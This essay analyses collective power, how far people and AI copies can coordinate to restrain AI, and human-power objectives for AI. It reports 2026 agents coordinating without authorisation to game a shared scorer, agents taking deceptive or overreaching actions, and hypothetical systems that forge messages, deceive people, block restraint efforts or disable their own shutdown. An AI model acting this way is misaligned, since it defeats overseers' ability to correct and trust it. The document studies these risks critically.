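Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, give a more exact condition. A group has the ability to frustrate someone's choice if two things are true: the members' combined action would stop her, and they would take that action if each wanted her stopped and cared enough. The second requirement corresponds to the middle column of the table about the beam. Unlike Simpson's test, it does not suppose that the members coordinate, so the group has to manage that itself.

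Suppose two strangers can block a traveller's way only by acting together. Let *v* be what blocking her is worth to each of them, and *c* what each loses by trying. If both try, each gets *v* − *c*, so with *v* = 5 and *c* = 1 each gains 4. If only one tries, that stranger loses *c*. The game has two relevant equilibria. In one, both try whenever *v* is at least *c*. In the other, neither ever tries, even if *v* rises to 5 million, because each expects the other to hold back. The strangers are able to block her in the first equilibrium but not in the second, although their strength, available actions and desires are the same in both.

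Ingham and Lovett add that an ability dominates only if it is not sufficiently constrained. Someone could in principle want to keep her flatmate indoors badly enough to go to prison for it, but that possibility is *ignorable* because nobody would behave differently if it became common knowledge that she had no such wish. A possibility can be improbable without being ignorable. A wife may be certain that her husband would never use a legal right to stop her from working, but employers who are less sure may not bother to recruit her, so his power still affects her life.

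Their treatment of the Dalit follows from this. Suppose every villager rejects caste and believes all the others do too. If they all secretly came to support it, each would still expect to attack alone, so none would attack. They therefore lack the ability to attack him, and so do not dominate him. But if everyone takes it for granted that villagers enforce caste rules together, the Dalit is dominated even when the only villagers at the well that day are the few who wouldn't enforce them.

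Simpson could reply that nothing outside the group restrains it. Each villager is restrained by her belief about her neighbours, which is outside her own will, but those neighbours are the rest of the group, and its members could come to expect something else. Whether this matters depends on whether a group's expectations are more like a kind master's mood, which the master can change at will, or a locked door. They are probably closer to the door, because no one can change them by deciding to, though rumours and speeches have sometimes changed them quickly.

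### The public and the mob

Anyone who denies that an unorganised mob has power must explain how an unorganised public can control its rulers. Republicans can't reply that the public is organised, because they rely on it when the organised channels have failed. Nor can they reply that citizens could rise up if they all chose to, since the people near the jogger's park could also act together if they all chose to.

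Both articles apply the same test to the public and the mob, and the result depends on the circumstances. Lovett and Pettit argue that in a healthy democracy, people who protest against an abuse of power can expect others to back them, and everybody knows this. Civic groups watch the government and can organise resistance, and people remember past protests that they can use as a plan. Somebody who tried to rouse the same citizens against a random neighbour would meet disapproval or opposition. Ingham and Lovett likewise treat popular control as a product of institutions and political culture. They say the subjects of Europe's old monarchies might have controlled their rulers by threatening revolution, but normally couldn't because they had no means of coordinating.

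This is consistent, but it makes the existence of popular control a factual claim that may be false. Lovett and Pettit concede that popular control may fail where authorities intimidate citizens, or where citizens are too indifferent to join a protest. Restraining a government also takes a great many people, whereas mugging a jogger takes only two. If recruiting each new member were equally hard for groups of every size, mobs would be far more capable than publics, so institutions have to do a lot to make publics the more capable of the two.

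A government can also make that work harder. Lovett and Pettit credit good government with preventing mob violence by raising the barriers to cooperation among would-be attackers. A bad government can raise the same barriers among protesters by banning meetings, closing newspapers and planting informers. If officials could do this whenever they liked, the public could resist only with their permission, and republicans don't accept freedom that depends on permission. The best reply is that the first newspaper closure would set off resistance while citizens could still mount it. That seems right for a sudden attack on their liberties, but less so for a slow one in which no single step looks worth resisting.

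A public that can act against its rulers does not always leave individuals alone, either. The white customers in the segregated café were also voters, and could have been capable of resisting a governor who overstepped his powers. A team's power depends on which targets its members will recognise together, and people can learn to see an unpopular minority as a threat to the constitution. Lovett and Pettit say only that the norms behind resistance are "likely" to protect individuals, and their argument supports no stronger claim.

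Simpson's solution is to accept that the mob and the public both have power, but to reject the idea that exposure to power is enough to make a person unfree. Free people then rely on others' *civic virtue*, their settled disposition not to invade one another's lives. He accepts that something is still wrong between the kind master and her slave, and is sympathetic to Kolodny's view that the wrong lies in the slave's inferior standing. The debate continues in Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), which takes up Kolodny's contrast between being in someone's power and having inferior standing.

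### Ability by degrees

Another response is to treat power as a matter of degree. Lawford-Smith's work on political feasibility suggests measuring it by how likely an agent is to succeed if it tries. For an unorganised group, the useful measure is the probability that the members would bring about the outcome if they all wanted it. This is close to 1 for the strangers in plain view, close to 0 for those divided by the wall, and 1/4 for the three operators who toss coins to choose a breaker.

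Republicans can use probabilities and still tell the slave that his master's reliable kindness doesn't make him free, because the probability that someone will want to interfere is different from the probability that they would succeed if they tried. Suppose a master has one chance in a thousand of turning cruel, and would then be certain to succeed. Two people near the park are already determined to attack the jogger, but have one chance in a thousand of ever finding each other. Both victims face the same danger. The republican complaint is that the slave's safety depends entirely on what his master wants, whereas the jogger is protected whatever her neighbours want. Lovett and Pettit describe protection as raising the probability that others will not interfere, however inclined they may be.

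By this measure, the three masters have a great deal of power over the slave, because if they all wanted to attack him, one of them would surely mention it. That fits his fear better than the claim that they have no power over him. It also implies that nobody is ever completely free of domination. Carter and Shnayderman (2019), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, raise a similar objection to Christian List and Laura Valentini's view that the mere possibility of a constraint makes a person unfree. They object that this view makes unfreedom ubiquitous. If unfreedom comes in degrees, it may still be everywhere, but in very unequal amounts. The hard question is then how much protection is enough, and Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, finds the republican answer too vague to settle whether republican freedom is possible.

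Simpson doubts that degrees would make the problem small. He thinks people in rich, stable countries underestimate how easily a crowd can form, because they rarely see it happen. A simple calculation partly supports him. Suppose 1,000 people live near the park and all of them want to attack the jogger. They form 499,500 pairs, and each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of managing to team up. She would have almost nothing to fear from any particular pair, but if the pairs' chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 39%. Lovett and Pettit ask whether she can look any given pair in the eye, and she could pass that test without being safe in the park.

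A group's score also depends on how long it has. Two strangers who argue for ten minutes about how to lift a beam have failed if the man under it has five minutes to live. Given ten years, almost any population could organise itself, and then the mob and the public would both be powerful again, as Simpson says they are. So a claim that the public can control its rulers needs a time limit, which has to be based on how quickly the rulers can act. If a minister can empty the treasury in a week and the public needs a year to organise against him, the public may be able to punish him but not stop him.

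## How well humans and AI systems coordinate in practice

People can restrain AI systems only if enough of them act together in time, just as a public must to stop a minister from emptying the treasury. AI systems that need one another's help to resist face the same condition. Coalition logic assigns joint strategies to both groups, whether or not their members can coordinate. If ten systems at ten companies could disable a safeguard by acting in the same second, then [C]φ (coalition C can force outcome φ) is true of them even if none can detect the others. Anyone who discounts that formula for scattered people should also discount it for scattered AI systems. Whether people or AI systems coordinate more easily is an empirical question.

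How well AI systems coordinate depends on which systems are involved. Copies of one system run on the same *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. They reason alike, but each usually has its own conversation and shares no memory with the rest. Different systems from one developer may reason less alike, but the developer can give them common instructions, a message channel or a shared random signal. Rival systems have no common developer, but they may still behave alike. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which even distinct language models, the systems behind chatbots, produced strikingly similar outputs.

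### Why copies can match but not divide

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes two robots that start midway between two charging bays and must each take a different one. They choose at the same time. If the robots are identical, they make the same decision whatever strategy they follow, so both drive to the same bay. Identical robots would succeed if the task were instead to meet at either bay.

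Randomness helps only up to a point. Suppose *N* copies choose among *K* options by separate draws from the same probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ. The chance that they all choose the same option is

*p*₁ᴺ + *p*₂ᴺ + … + *p*ₖᴺ

which is 1 if they always favour one option. The chance that they all choose different options is at most

(1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

as Yuan and colleagues show, and it is highest when every option is equally likely. Two copies with two bays therefore separate at most half the time. Ten copies with ten different jobs cover them all about once in 2,800 attempts. More intelligence doesn't raise these limits as long as nothing tells the copies apart.

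If copies replaced the three operators, they could stop the AI system every time by sharing a habit of pulling A, and 31 copies would do as well as three. Copies that replaced Ann and Ben would do no better than two people tossing coins. Numbering the copies solves this if they also share a rule, such as "copy 1 takes the valve and copy 2 takes the gate".

Repetition alone may not help agents coordinate. *LoopBench* (2025) has agents in a ring choose between two colours and try to differ from their neighbours. The paper leaves out fixed greedy rules, which provably fail in a symmetric ring. For instance, if all the agents follow such a rule and start on red, they all switch to blue, then back to red.

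Similarity between agents might partly substitute for a binding commitment. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) models agents who treat their own change of plan as evidence that similar agents will make the same change. Suppose Tanya and Cinque both plan to stay silent, and *b* is the probability that he would switch to confessing if she did. If she stays silent, she serves one year in prison. If she confesses, she serves five years if he also switches and none if he doesn't, which averages 5*b* years. She therefore stays silent if *b* is more than one in five.

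For exact copies, *b* is 1, and the paper proves that they must then reach the best result available to players who all use the same strategy. Copies are exact only if they have the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. The proof doesn't help the two robots, because the best strategy they can both use is to toss a coin.

### Experiments without communication

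*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen language models in single-round games. Each player was told only the payoffs and that the other players were running the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the result of the worst equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy.

In two-player games, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four. The other eleven models, which were much smaller, mostly gained in games where the players had to match. Several scored below −0.5 in games where the players had to differ, because the shared habit that helped them match worked against them.

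The two stronger models also did well when their copies had to choose differently. Copies drawing from identical probabilities could hardly have managed this, so something must have differed between them. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player index to break the tie, but also that they queried the copies as Players 1 and 2. If the prompts showed those labels, the stronger models may have made better use of them.

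Larger groups did much worse. Sinishaw and colleagues put the eleven smaller models into two teams of two or three agents each. The best score in the coordination game with two actions was 0.13. When the game had a third action, one of the two models that had scored 0.13 fell to −0.12. Testing the two stronger models in teams would have cost too much, so the result may not apply to them. The experiment had no human players for comparison.

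Yuan and colleagues studied what copies need to divide a task. Two copies had ten steps to collect eight balls, choosing at the same time and without exchanging messages. In one version, they collected a ball only if exactly one of them chose it. With no randomness in their choices, they never finished. Naming one "Leader" and the other "Follower" changed nothing, because the names didn't specify which balls each should choose. Randomness led them to choose different balls on some steps, but it hurt their performance in another version where both had to choose the same ball.

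Asking each copy to predict its partner had a similar weakness. The predictions were more than 90% accurate when the copies had to choose the same ball, but only about 30% accurate when they had to choose different ones. Yuan and colleagues then told each copy to work out from the scene whether the team should gather, divide or take turns, and to use its role to decide which part to take. The success rate across all tasks rose to 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for copies that predicted each other from the same information. The researchers gave the copies this method in advance. A developer could do the same for all its systems, but rival developers would have to agree on the method or arrive at it separately.

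*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people, using questions from experiments on about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions, and the score was how often two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. Players were told to pick any answer, to guess what a partner would pick, or to try to match a partner's answer. The main comparison used seven models from three families, with 90 runs for each question.

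The models gave matching answers more often than people did when told only to pick one. That is evidence of uniformity more than skill, since people who are just picking aren't trying to match. When both were trying to match, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the focal point often depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help. One model wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then chose the first answer on the list, although the list was in random order. Telling the models to choose the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised them to the human level or above.

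Models from the same family also matched more often than a mixed group did. These experiments suggest that AI systems have their clearest advantage when copies of one model have to do the same thing. The advantage shrinks when they have to divide a task or match a different developer's model, and nobody has tested either situation at the scale of a society.

### When agents found a way to communicate

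In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another discovered that they could exchange messages on a shared board. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of the agents joined a single unauthorised effort against an outside company, Hugging Face. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, roughly 95% of the agents were running one internal model and the rest another OpenAI model, so the cooperation was mostly between copies of the same model.

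With a communication channel, the copies could divide their work. One agent became the main coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Agents that received assignments often passed parts on to others. They developed signals for claiming a job or calling a halt, and some risked their own tasks on experiments to gain information for the rest. For several days, they largely agreed. METR reported nothing to suggest that they needed binding commitments, because their interests already coincided.

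This incident is strong evidence that agents can organise themselves quickly, but weak evidence that they have a stable shared aim. METR traces the common objective to the agents' tasks. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and the same automated scorer would judge all of the agents, so one method of deceiving it would have helped them all. The incident didn't test whether they would have kept cooperating if one agent's success had prevented another's, or whether they would have found a shared aim in a different setting.

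The 700 agents that joined were the vast majority of those using the board at the time, so the 500 or so that didn't join were not necessarily unwilling. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. METR also cautions that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A month earlier, METR (2026) had reported that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks, but that it knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The July effort mostly fits that pattern, since its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

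### Attempts to slow AI development

People who wanted to slow AI development in 2026 could talk to one another freely. In 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed an open letter supporting a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The 2026 attempts to slow development involved people much closer to the decisions. The table compares these attempts with government restrictions imposed that year.

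| Attempt | Communication | Agreement | Binding commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Public statement | To ask for the tools to slow down | None |
| Executives' statements, September | Public statements | On a slower pace in general | None |
| White House accord, September | Direct talks | On internal controls and outside audits | None |
| US–China dialogue, from September | Talks and a channel for alerts | To keep talking | None on pace |
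| Anthropic's delay, November | Public announcement | Not needed for one company | None |
| US restrictions on particular models | Government orders | Not needed | Yes, while in force |

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories say companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace deliberately. They do not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

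A letter like this can still help. In Hawke's game with three actions, a player may be stuck because she doesn't know that her partner wants the same thing. Public signatures remove some of that doubt. But the signatories didn't promise to do anything themselves, and they may not agree on a plan. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, commented that the idea works only if it is international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

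Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that a slowdown might be needed, but that no company could slow down alone without falling behind. The remedy depends on whether this really is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would rather race whatever its rivals do, so talk won't help without enforcement. If each would instead slow down once it was sure the others would too, reliable assurances might be enough. Public statements don't reveal which is true, because a company in either position has reason to call for everyone to slow down.

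On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside companies, coordination across the industry, and eventually a global agreement.

The law firm Holland & Knight warns that US antitrust law could treat a pacing agreement between AI companies as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. An enforceable contract like the one that would help the 100 people on the project might therefore be unlawful for AI companies unless the government helps them.

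President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. On 29 September, however, he and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

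Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before a meeting in Shenzhen that the two governments would alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models. He also said that their interests would "not always coincide". An alert channel may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it gives neither country a reason to slow its AI development.

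On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But he also called a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He asked for legislation that would bind every company.

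Delaying training requires a sacrifice, so it is better evidence of willingness than a signature. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic's own documents show when training was due to start, and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. Anthropic also kept releasing products on schedule. These are serious objections to treating the delay as a commitment. Rivals who can't verify the delay have little reason to match it, even if it is real.

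OpenAI's leaders replied within hours with a proposal for flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), they did not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. So by the end of November, the companies agreed on a direction but not on how fast to move or who would enforce the rules.

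Governments can enforce limits when they choose to. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model, as Fortune (2026) reported. These measures covered particular models and did not set a common pace for the industry. But they show that a few officials could impose restraints that more than a thousand employees had requested but could not enforce.

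### Who belongs to the human coalition

In coalition logic, "humanity" includes the executives, engineers, investors and customers who want an AI system to keep running, and the definition assumes they would help stop it. If they won't, the more useful question is whether everyone else could succeed against both them and the system.

In the earlier example, at least ten of the 31 operators must pull the live breaker to stop the system, but they don't know whether it is A or B. Suppose some of them side with the system's owner. If the others know who the defectors are, any 20 loyal operators can guarantee a stop by sending ten to each breaker, so the group can tolerate eleven defectors. If they don't know, the plan has to include all 31, with 15 on A and 16 on B. Six defectors on A would leave only nine reliable pulls there, so the plan is safe against only five. Not knowing who has defected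 therefore cuts the number of defectors the group can tolerate by more than half.

The minimum size of a coalition depends on its goal. A handful of people can postpone one company's training run. Slowing the most advanced AI everywhere takes more people, but perhaps not many more, because few companies can train such models. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If every US company stopped and Chinese developers continued at the same rate, the most advanced AI would probably start improving again within about a year. A longer pause would require Chinese companies or their government to join.

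A small coalition is easier to organise, but its power can make humanity as a whole look more powerful than it is. In coalition logic, a coalition never loses an ability by gaining members, so if a few dozen executives and officials can slow AI development, humanity can too. The formula stating that humanity can do this would be true even if the other eight billion people could do nothing without those few.

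### Whether AI will weaken or help human coordination

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work. As AI replaces that work, companies and governments have less reason to respond to people. Losses in one area can spread to others, because economic power can buy political influence and shape culture.

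The project with 100 workers shows how this could happen. It halts if 60 refuse to work, so it needs at least 41 workers. If AI can do the work of 20 people, halting the project takes 80 refusals, and if AI can do the work of 40, it takes all 100. The workers' coordination problem therefore gets harder as AI becomes able to do more of the work. Once AI can do the work of 41 people, the workers lose the coalitional ability to halt the project, because it can continue even if they all refuse.

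Bribery gets cheaper as the number of refusals needed to halt a project rises. In a group of 100, a sponsor who can see only whether the project continues has to pay 41 people if 60 refusals would halt it, but only one if all 100 must refuse.

People could keep political power after losing economic leverage. Pensioners keep their votes and incomes after they stop working, and laws passed while people still have leverage might protect everyone in a similar way. One objection is that pensioners' rights depend on institutions that still need other people's work and cooperation. No society has yet had to protect its members' rights when it needed work or cooperation from hardly any of them. The loss of leverage could also be too gradual to provoke resistance.

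AI tools could also make coordination easier. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to read people's opinions on a political question and draft a statement that the group could endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Similar tools might help the operators on the conference call agree on which town should lose its power, but they would not stop an operator from taking a bribe.

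People could even use the uniformity of AI copies to coordinate. Suppose each of 31 operators who can't communicate asks a copy of the same AI assistant which breaker to pull. If each copy has a 99% chance of answering "A" and everyone follows the advice, all 31 choose the same breaker about 73% of the time. If they tossed coins instead, they would almost never all match. But the operators would depend on the assistant and on whoever trained it. If it shared its developer or its aims with the system they wanted to stop, it could give them conflicting answers or tell the system which breaker they were about to pull.

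## Measures of human power that count people one at a time

Under coalition logic, humanity can do everything that a few dozen executives and officials could do together. The opposite approach is to measure how much one person can achieve, given how everyone else is likely to behave. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) develops such a measure as an objective for AI systems. A system with this objective would try to increase human power without guessing what any particular person wants. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the measure and derives most of its form from axioms.

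### From goals to bits

A goal here is a set of states of the world, and a person attains it when the world enters one of them. A person's *capability* for a goal *g* is the discounted probability of attaining it:

C(*g*) = 1 if the world already meets the goal, 0 if play has ended without it, and otherwise γ × the average of C(*g*) in the next state

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes slower routes to a goal count for less. The average depends on a model of human behaviour. The person acts as the model predicts someone who wants *g* would act, including any mistakes, and the AI system follows its own policy.

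Other people's behaviour depends on their goals, which the system doesn't know, so one of the axioms averages their behaviour over all the goals they might have. In the 2025 version these goals are independent of one another, so one person's wish to stop an AI system is no evidence that anyone else shares it.

A person's *individual power*, measured in bits, combines their capabilities for all possible goals:

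I = log₂ Σ C(*g*)^ζ

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which makes a choice between two certain outcomes worth more than a choice between two coin tosses. Heitzig and Potham favour an exponent of 2, which gives log₂ *k* bits to someone who can bring about any of *k* outcomes and −log₂ *k* bits to someone who faces *k* equally likely outcomes and can't influence them.

The score for a whole population is

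P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum is over people. An axiom called *individualism* requires this score to depend only on the individual powers. The number ξ sets how strongly the score favours the least powerful. If ξ is 1 and two people have one bit each, no gain for one of them can make up for the other's loss of that bit. The AI system would then combine these scores over time and tend to choose actions that raise the total.

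An older measure, *empowerment*, measures how much a person's actions can affect the future, regardless of the person's goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of how ignoring goals can mislead. A person has four possible goals and three moves. A board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals gives the person 9 bits of empowerment, while controls that make every goal attainable give only about 3.7. A measure based on capabilities avoids this mistake, although the paper doesn't claim that such a measure would be a safe objective by itself.

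### Three buttons

Suppose three people each have one button, and an AI system stops only if all three press. Each person independently wants it stopped with probability 1/2, and otherwise wants it to keep running. Only those who want it stopped press their buttons. There is only one round, so we can ignore discounting.

Someone who wants a stop gets it only if both of the others want it too, which gives a capability of 1/4. Someone who wants the system to keep running can make sure of it by not pressing, which gives a capability of 1. With an exponent of 2, that person's power is

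log₂((1/4)² + 1²) ≈ 0.09 bits

A person with sole control of the system would have log₂(1² + 1²), or 1 bit. The table compares some other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Capability for stopping | Capability for continued running | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole controller | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the other two, if one person has sole control | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| All three must press | 1/4 | 1 | 0.09 |
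| At least two must press | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.17 |
| Nobody can stop the system | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The figures are based on only two goals, the two final outcomes. Heitzig and Potham do the same in some of their calculations, but their axioms also require a goal that the starting state already meets. Including one such goal would add 1 to every sum inside the logarithm and change the figures but not their order.

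In coalition logic, the three people have full control over stopping in every arrangement except the last. When all three must press, they have tacit ability too, because not pressing would defeat the goal. Yet each person's score is only slightly higher than for a system nobody can stop. With 31 people and 31 buttons, it would be about a billionth of a billionth of a bit.

The low score comes from averaging over the others' goals, not from any difficulty in coordinating: 1/4 is the chance that two other people happen to want the same thing. The score is fair as a statement about one person, because nobody in the group can count on stopping the system. But it doesn't measure what would happen if all three wanted to stop it.

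Adding up the individual scores can't capture what people can do together. Suppose instead that each of the three people has a separate AI system. Pressing a button gives a one-in-four chance of stopping that person's own system, and not pressing keeps it running. Each person again has capabilities of 1/4 and 1, and so 0.09 bits. The axiom of individualism therefore requires the population's score to be the same in both cases, even though the three people in the first case can guarantee a stop by acting together and no group in the second case can.

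Measures that count people one at a time can miss power that people would have if they organised, or even if they merely agreed. Coalition logic can instead credit people with power they have no way to use, because it gives strangers the same full control as a trained crew.

### Telephones, conventions and votes

These errors matter more if an AI system acts on the measure. Suppose its only instruction is to keep the formula "humans together can stop the system" true. It could cut every telephone line, forge messages between the operators and spread distrust, because none of this affects what the breakers do. The formula would rule out cutting the wires to the buttons, but the system could still replace three buttons with eight billion and require everyone on Earth to press at once, which would make the buttons useless in practice.

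Heitzig and Potham's measure does better here because it includes a model of how people behave. Suppose each of three operators can pull breaker A, pull breaker B or leave both alone, and the system stops only if all three pull the same one. As before, each of the others wants a stop with probability 1/2. If those who want a stop choose a breaker by tossing a coin, an operator's capability for stopping is 1/16 and their power is about 0.006 bits. If they share a convention of pulling A, the capability rises to 1/4 and the power to 0.09 bits. A system that maximised this measure would therefore have a reason to teach people the convention, or to give them a telephone to agree on one.

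Heitzig and Potham, who designed the measure, intended this. They write that they want to encourage AI systems to share information, make commitments and improve human coordination and cooperation. In one example, an AI system shares a road with people whose norm is to drive on the right. The system predicts that they will follow the norm and that collisions would reduce their power, so it drives on the right too.

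In another example, a person has two buttons and wants the AI system to do one of two tasks. If the buttons have no labels, the person can only guess, and has −1 bit of power. If the system commits to what each button will do, a fully rational person has 1 bit. Here, the AI system makes a commitment to a person. People's commitments to one another affect the score only if they change the model's predictions of how people will behave.

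In the three-button example, though, a telephone would not raise anyone's score. The operators already know which button to press, and the measure treats the others' goals as coin tosses whatever they say on the telephone. Even if all three met and discovered that they wanted the system stopped, their scores would stay the same. For people who want to restrain an AI system, learning that they share this goal may be the most important use of communication.

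Under this measure, a system that people can stop by majority vote can score lower than one that nobody can stop. When a majority of three people can stop the system, each has 0.17 bits, more than when all three must press. With 31 voters, each gets their preferred outcome about 57% of the time, which gives −0.61 bits. A system that nobody can stop scores 0, because anyone who wants it to keep running is certain to be satisfied. On these assumptions, an AI system would score higher by making itself impossible to stop than by submitting to a majority vote of 31 people, or even of five.

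This result depends on the exponent. With 31 voters, the vote scores higher if the exponent is below about 1.24, which the axioms allow. The argument for an exponent of 2 compares a person who controls everything with one who leaves everything to "nature". In a large vote, most of what the measure treats as nature is other people's votes. Those votes make the result uncertain for each voter, and the measure penalises that uncertainty as it would penalise a coin toss.

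Organising can lower the score too. Suppose two of three voters agree to vote together, tossing a coin whenever they disagree. Each still gets their preferred outcome three times in four, so neither gains any measured power. The third voter loses all influence, and their measured power falls from 0.17 bits to −1. An AI system that maximised the population score would therefore have a reason to prevent the agreement. That might protect a minority from a faction, but the system would have the same reason to intervene if the two were organising to restrain it.

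The measure also does not always favour honest communication. Heitzig and Potham describe a game in which two people, each with one goal, can cooperate or defect.

| | Second person cooperates | Second person defects |
|---|---|---|
| First person cooperates | 3/4 each | First 1/3, second 1 |
| First person defects | First 1, second 1/3 | 1/6 each |

The entries are the probabilities that each person attains their goal. If both have correct beliefs about what the other will do, one cooperates and the other defects. But if an AI system convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate, because a 1/3 chance is better than 1/6. Each then has a 3/4 chance. With an exponent of 2 and ξ equal to 1, the two lies raise the population score from −3.32 to −1.83. An enforceable agreement to cooperate would raise it by the same amount, so the measure gives the system no reason to prefer the agreement.

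Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this incentive and suggest a penalty for gaps between what people believe about one another and how they are likely to behave. They note that the manipulation occurs only when it increases human power as they measure it, and they leave open whether it is undesirable. Leaving this open is hard to accept if people are supposed to keep control of the system, because people who have learned to act on its false reports about their neighbours will have trouble organising against it.

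Such a system might also resist permanent shutdown. Heitzig and Potham analyse one that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In most cases it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because once destroyed, it could no longer help the person achieve other goals.

There is little evidence yet about how the measure would affect human institutions. The experiment in the 2025 paper involved one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the AI system learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. According to the 2026 paper, a system with this objective would probably improve its communication with people, so that it can ask for confirmation and make commitments. The paper also suggests that the system would improve collective decisions, for instance by moderating conflicts fairly, but describes this as "our intuition".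 Heitzig and Potham also say they did not study people's ability to affect one another's power, which is how most organising works.

### Measures in between

The Banzhaf measure, an older measure of individual power from voting theory, is the probability that one person's vote decides the result when everyone else is equally likely to vote for or against. It is 1/4 when all three people must press, 1/2 when any two are enough, and 1 for a sole controller. In these examples, with an exponent of 1, Heitzig and Potham's formula would be log₂(1 + the Banzhaf measure). The Banzhaf measure doesn't penalise uncertainty, so it is higher for the vote among 31 people, where each vote is decisive about 14% of the time, than for a system that nobody can stop. But it still measures each voter's power separately.

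A measure can include several people and still count them one at a time. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies AI assistants whose help to a user reduces a bystander's influence. Its measure of "joint empowerment" adds the two people's individual scores, so it can reflect harm to the bystander but not what the pair could do by cooperating. People with more individual influence may also agree less. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) simulated a flock of 125 agents that each maximised their own empowerment, and the flock split into bands that moved in opposite directions. These were simple agents, not people, but the result is a reason not to assume that more influence for each member makes a group better at acting together.

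A measure could instead count only coalitions whose members can communicate. In *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977), Roger Myerson proposed a version of this in which links join players who can talk directly, and a coalition can cooperate only within the parts that these links connect. If two of the three operators can phone each other and the third is cut off, the three no longer count as a group that can stop the system. This rule seems right for two breakers that work equally well. It is too strict for the three buttons, where nobody needs to talk, and too lenient if someone has bribed one of the connected operators.

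Another suggestion is to count only coalitions with a working decision procedure, such as a union that can call a strike or a parliament that can pass a law. This would leave out 31 strangers whose only connection is a set of breakers, but it would also leave out the two strangers who could lift the beam together. In addition, a procedure that works for choosing a chairman may be far too slow for an emergency.

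Heitzig and Potham make a more promising proposal in a footnote but do not develop it. They would give any group its own *collective power*, based on its capability for collective goals, and calculate the population score from the powers of groups as well as individuals. In the version with two breakers and the option of leaving both alone, three operators who all want a stop but each choose a breaker by tossing a coin succeed one time in four. If they all want the system to keep running, they always succeed. As a group they would therefore have 0.09 bits of power. With a convention of pulling A, they would have one bit, as would the three people with one button each. This measure distinguishes strangers from a crew because it depends on how likely the members are to succeed if they share a goal, much like the feasibility measure based on Lawford-Smith's work.

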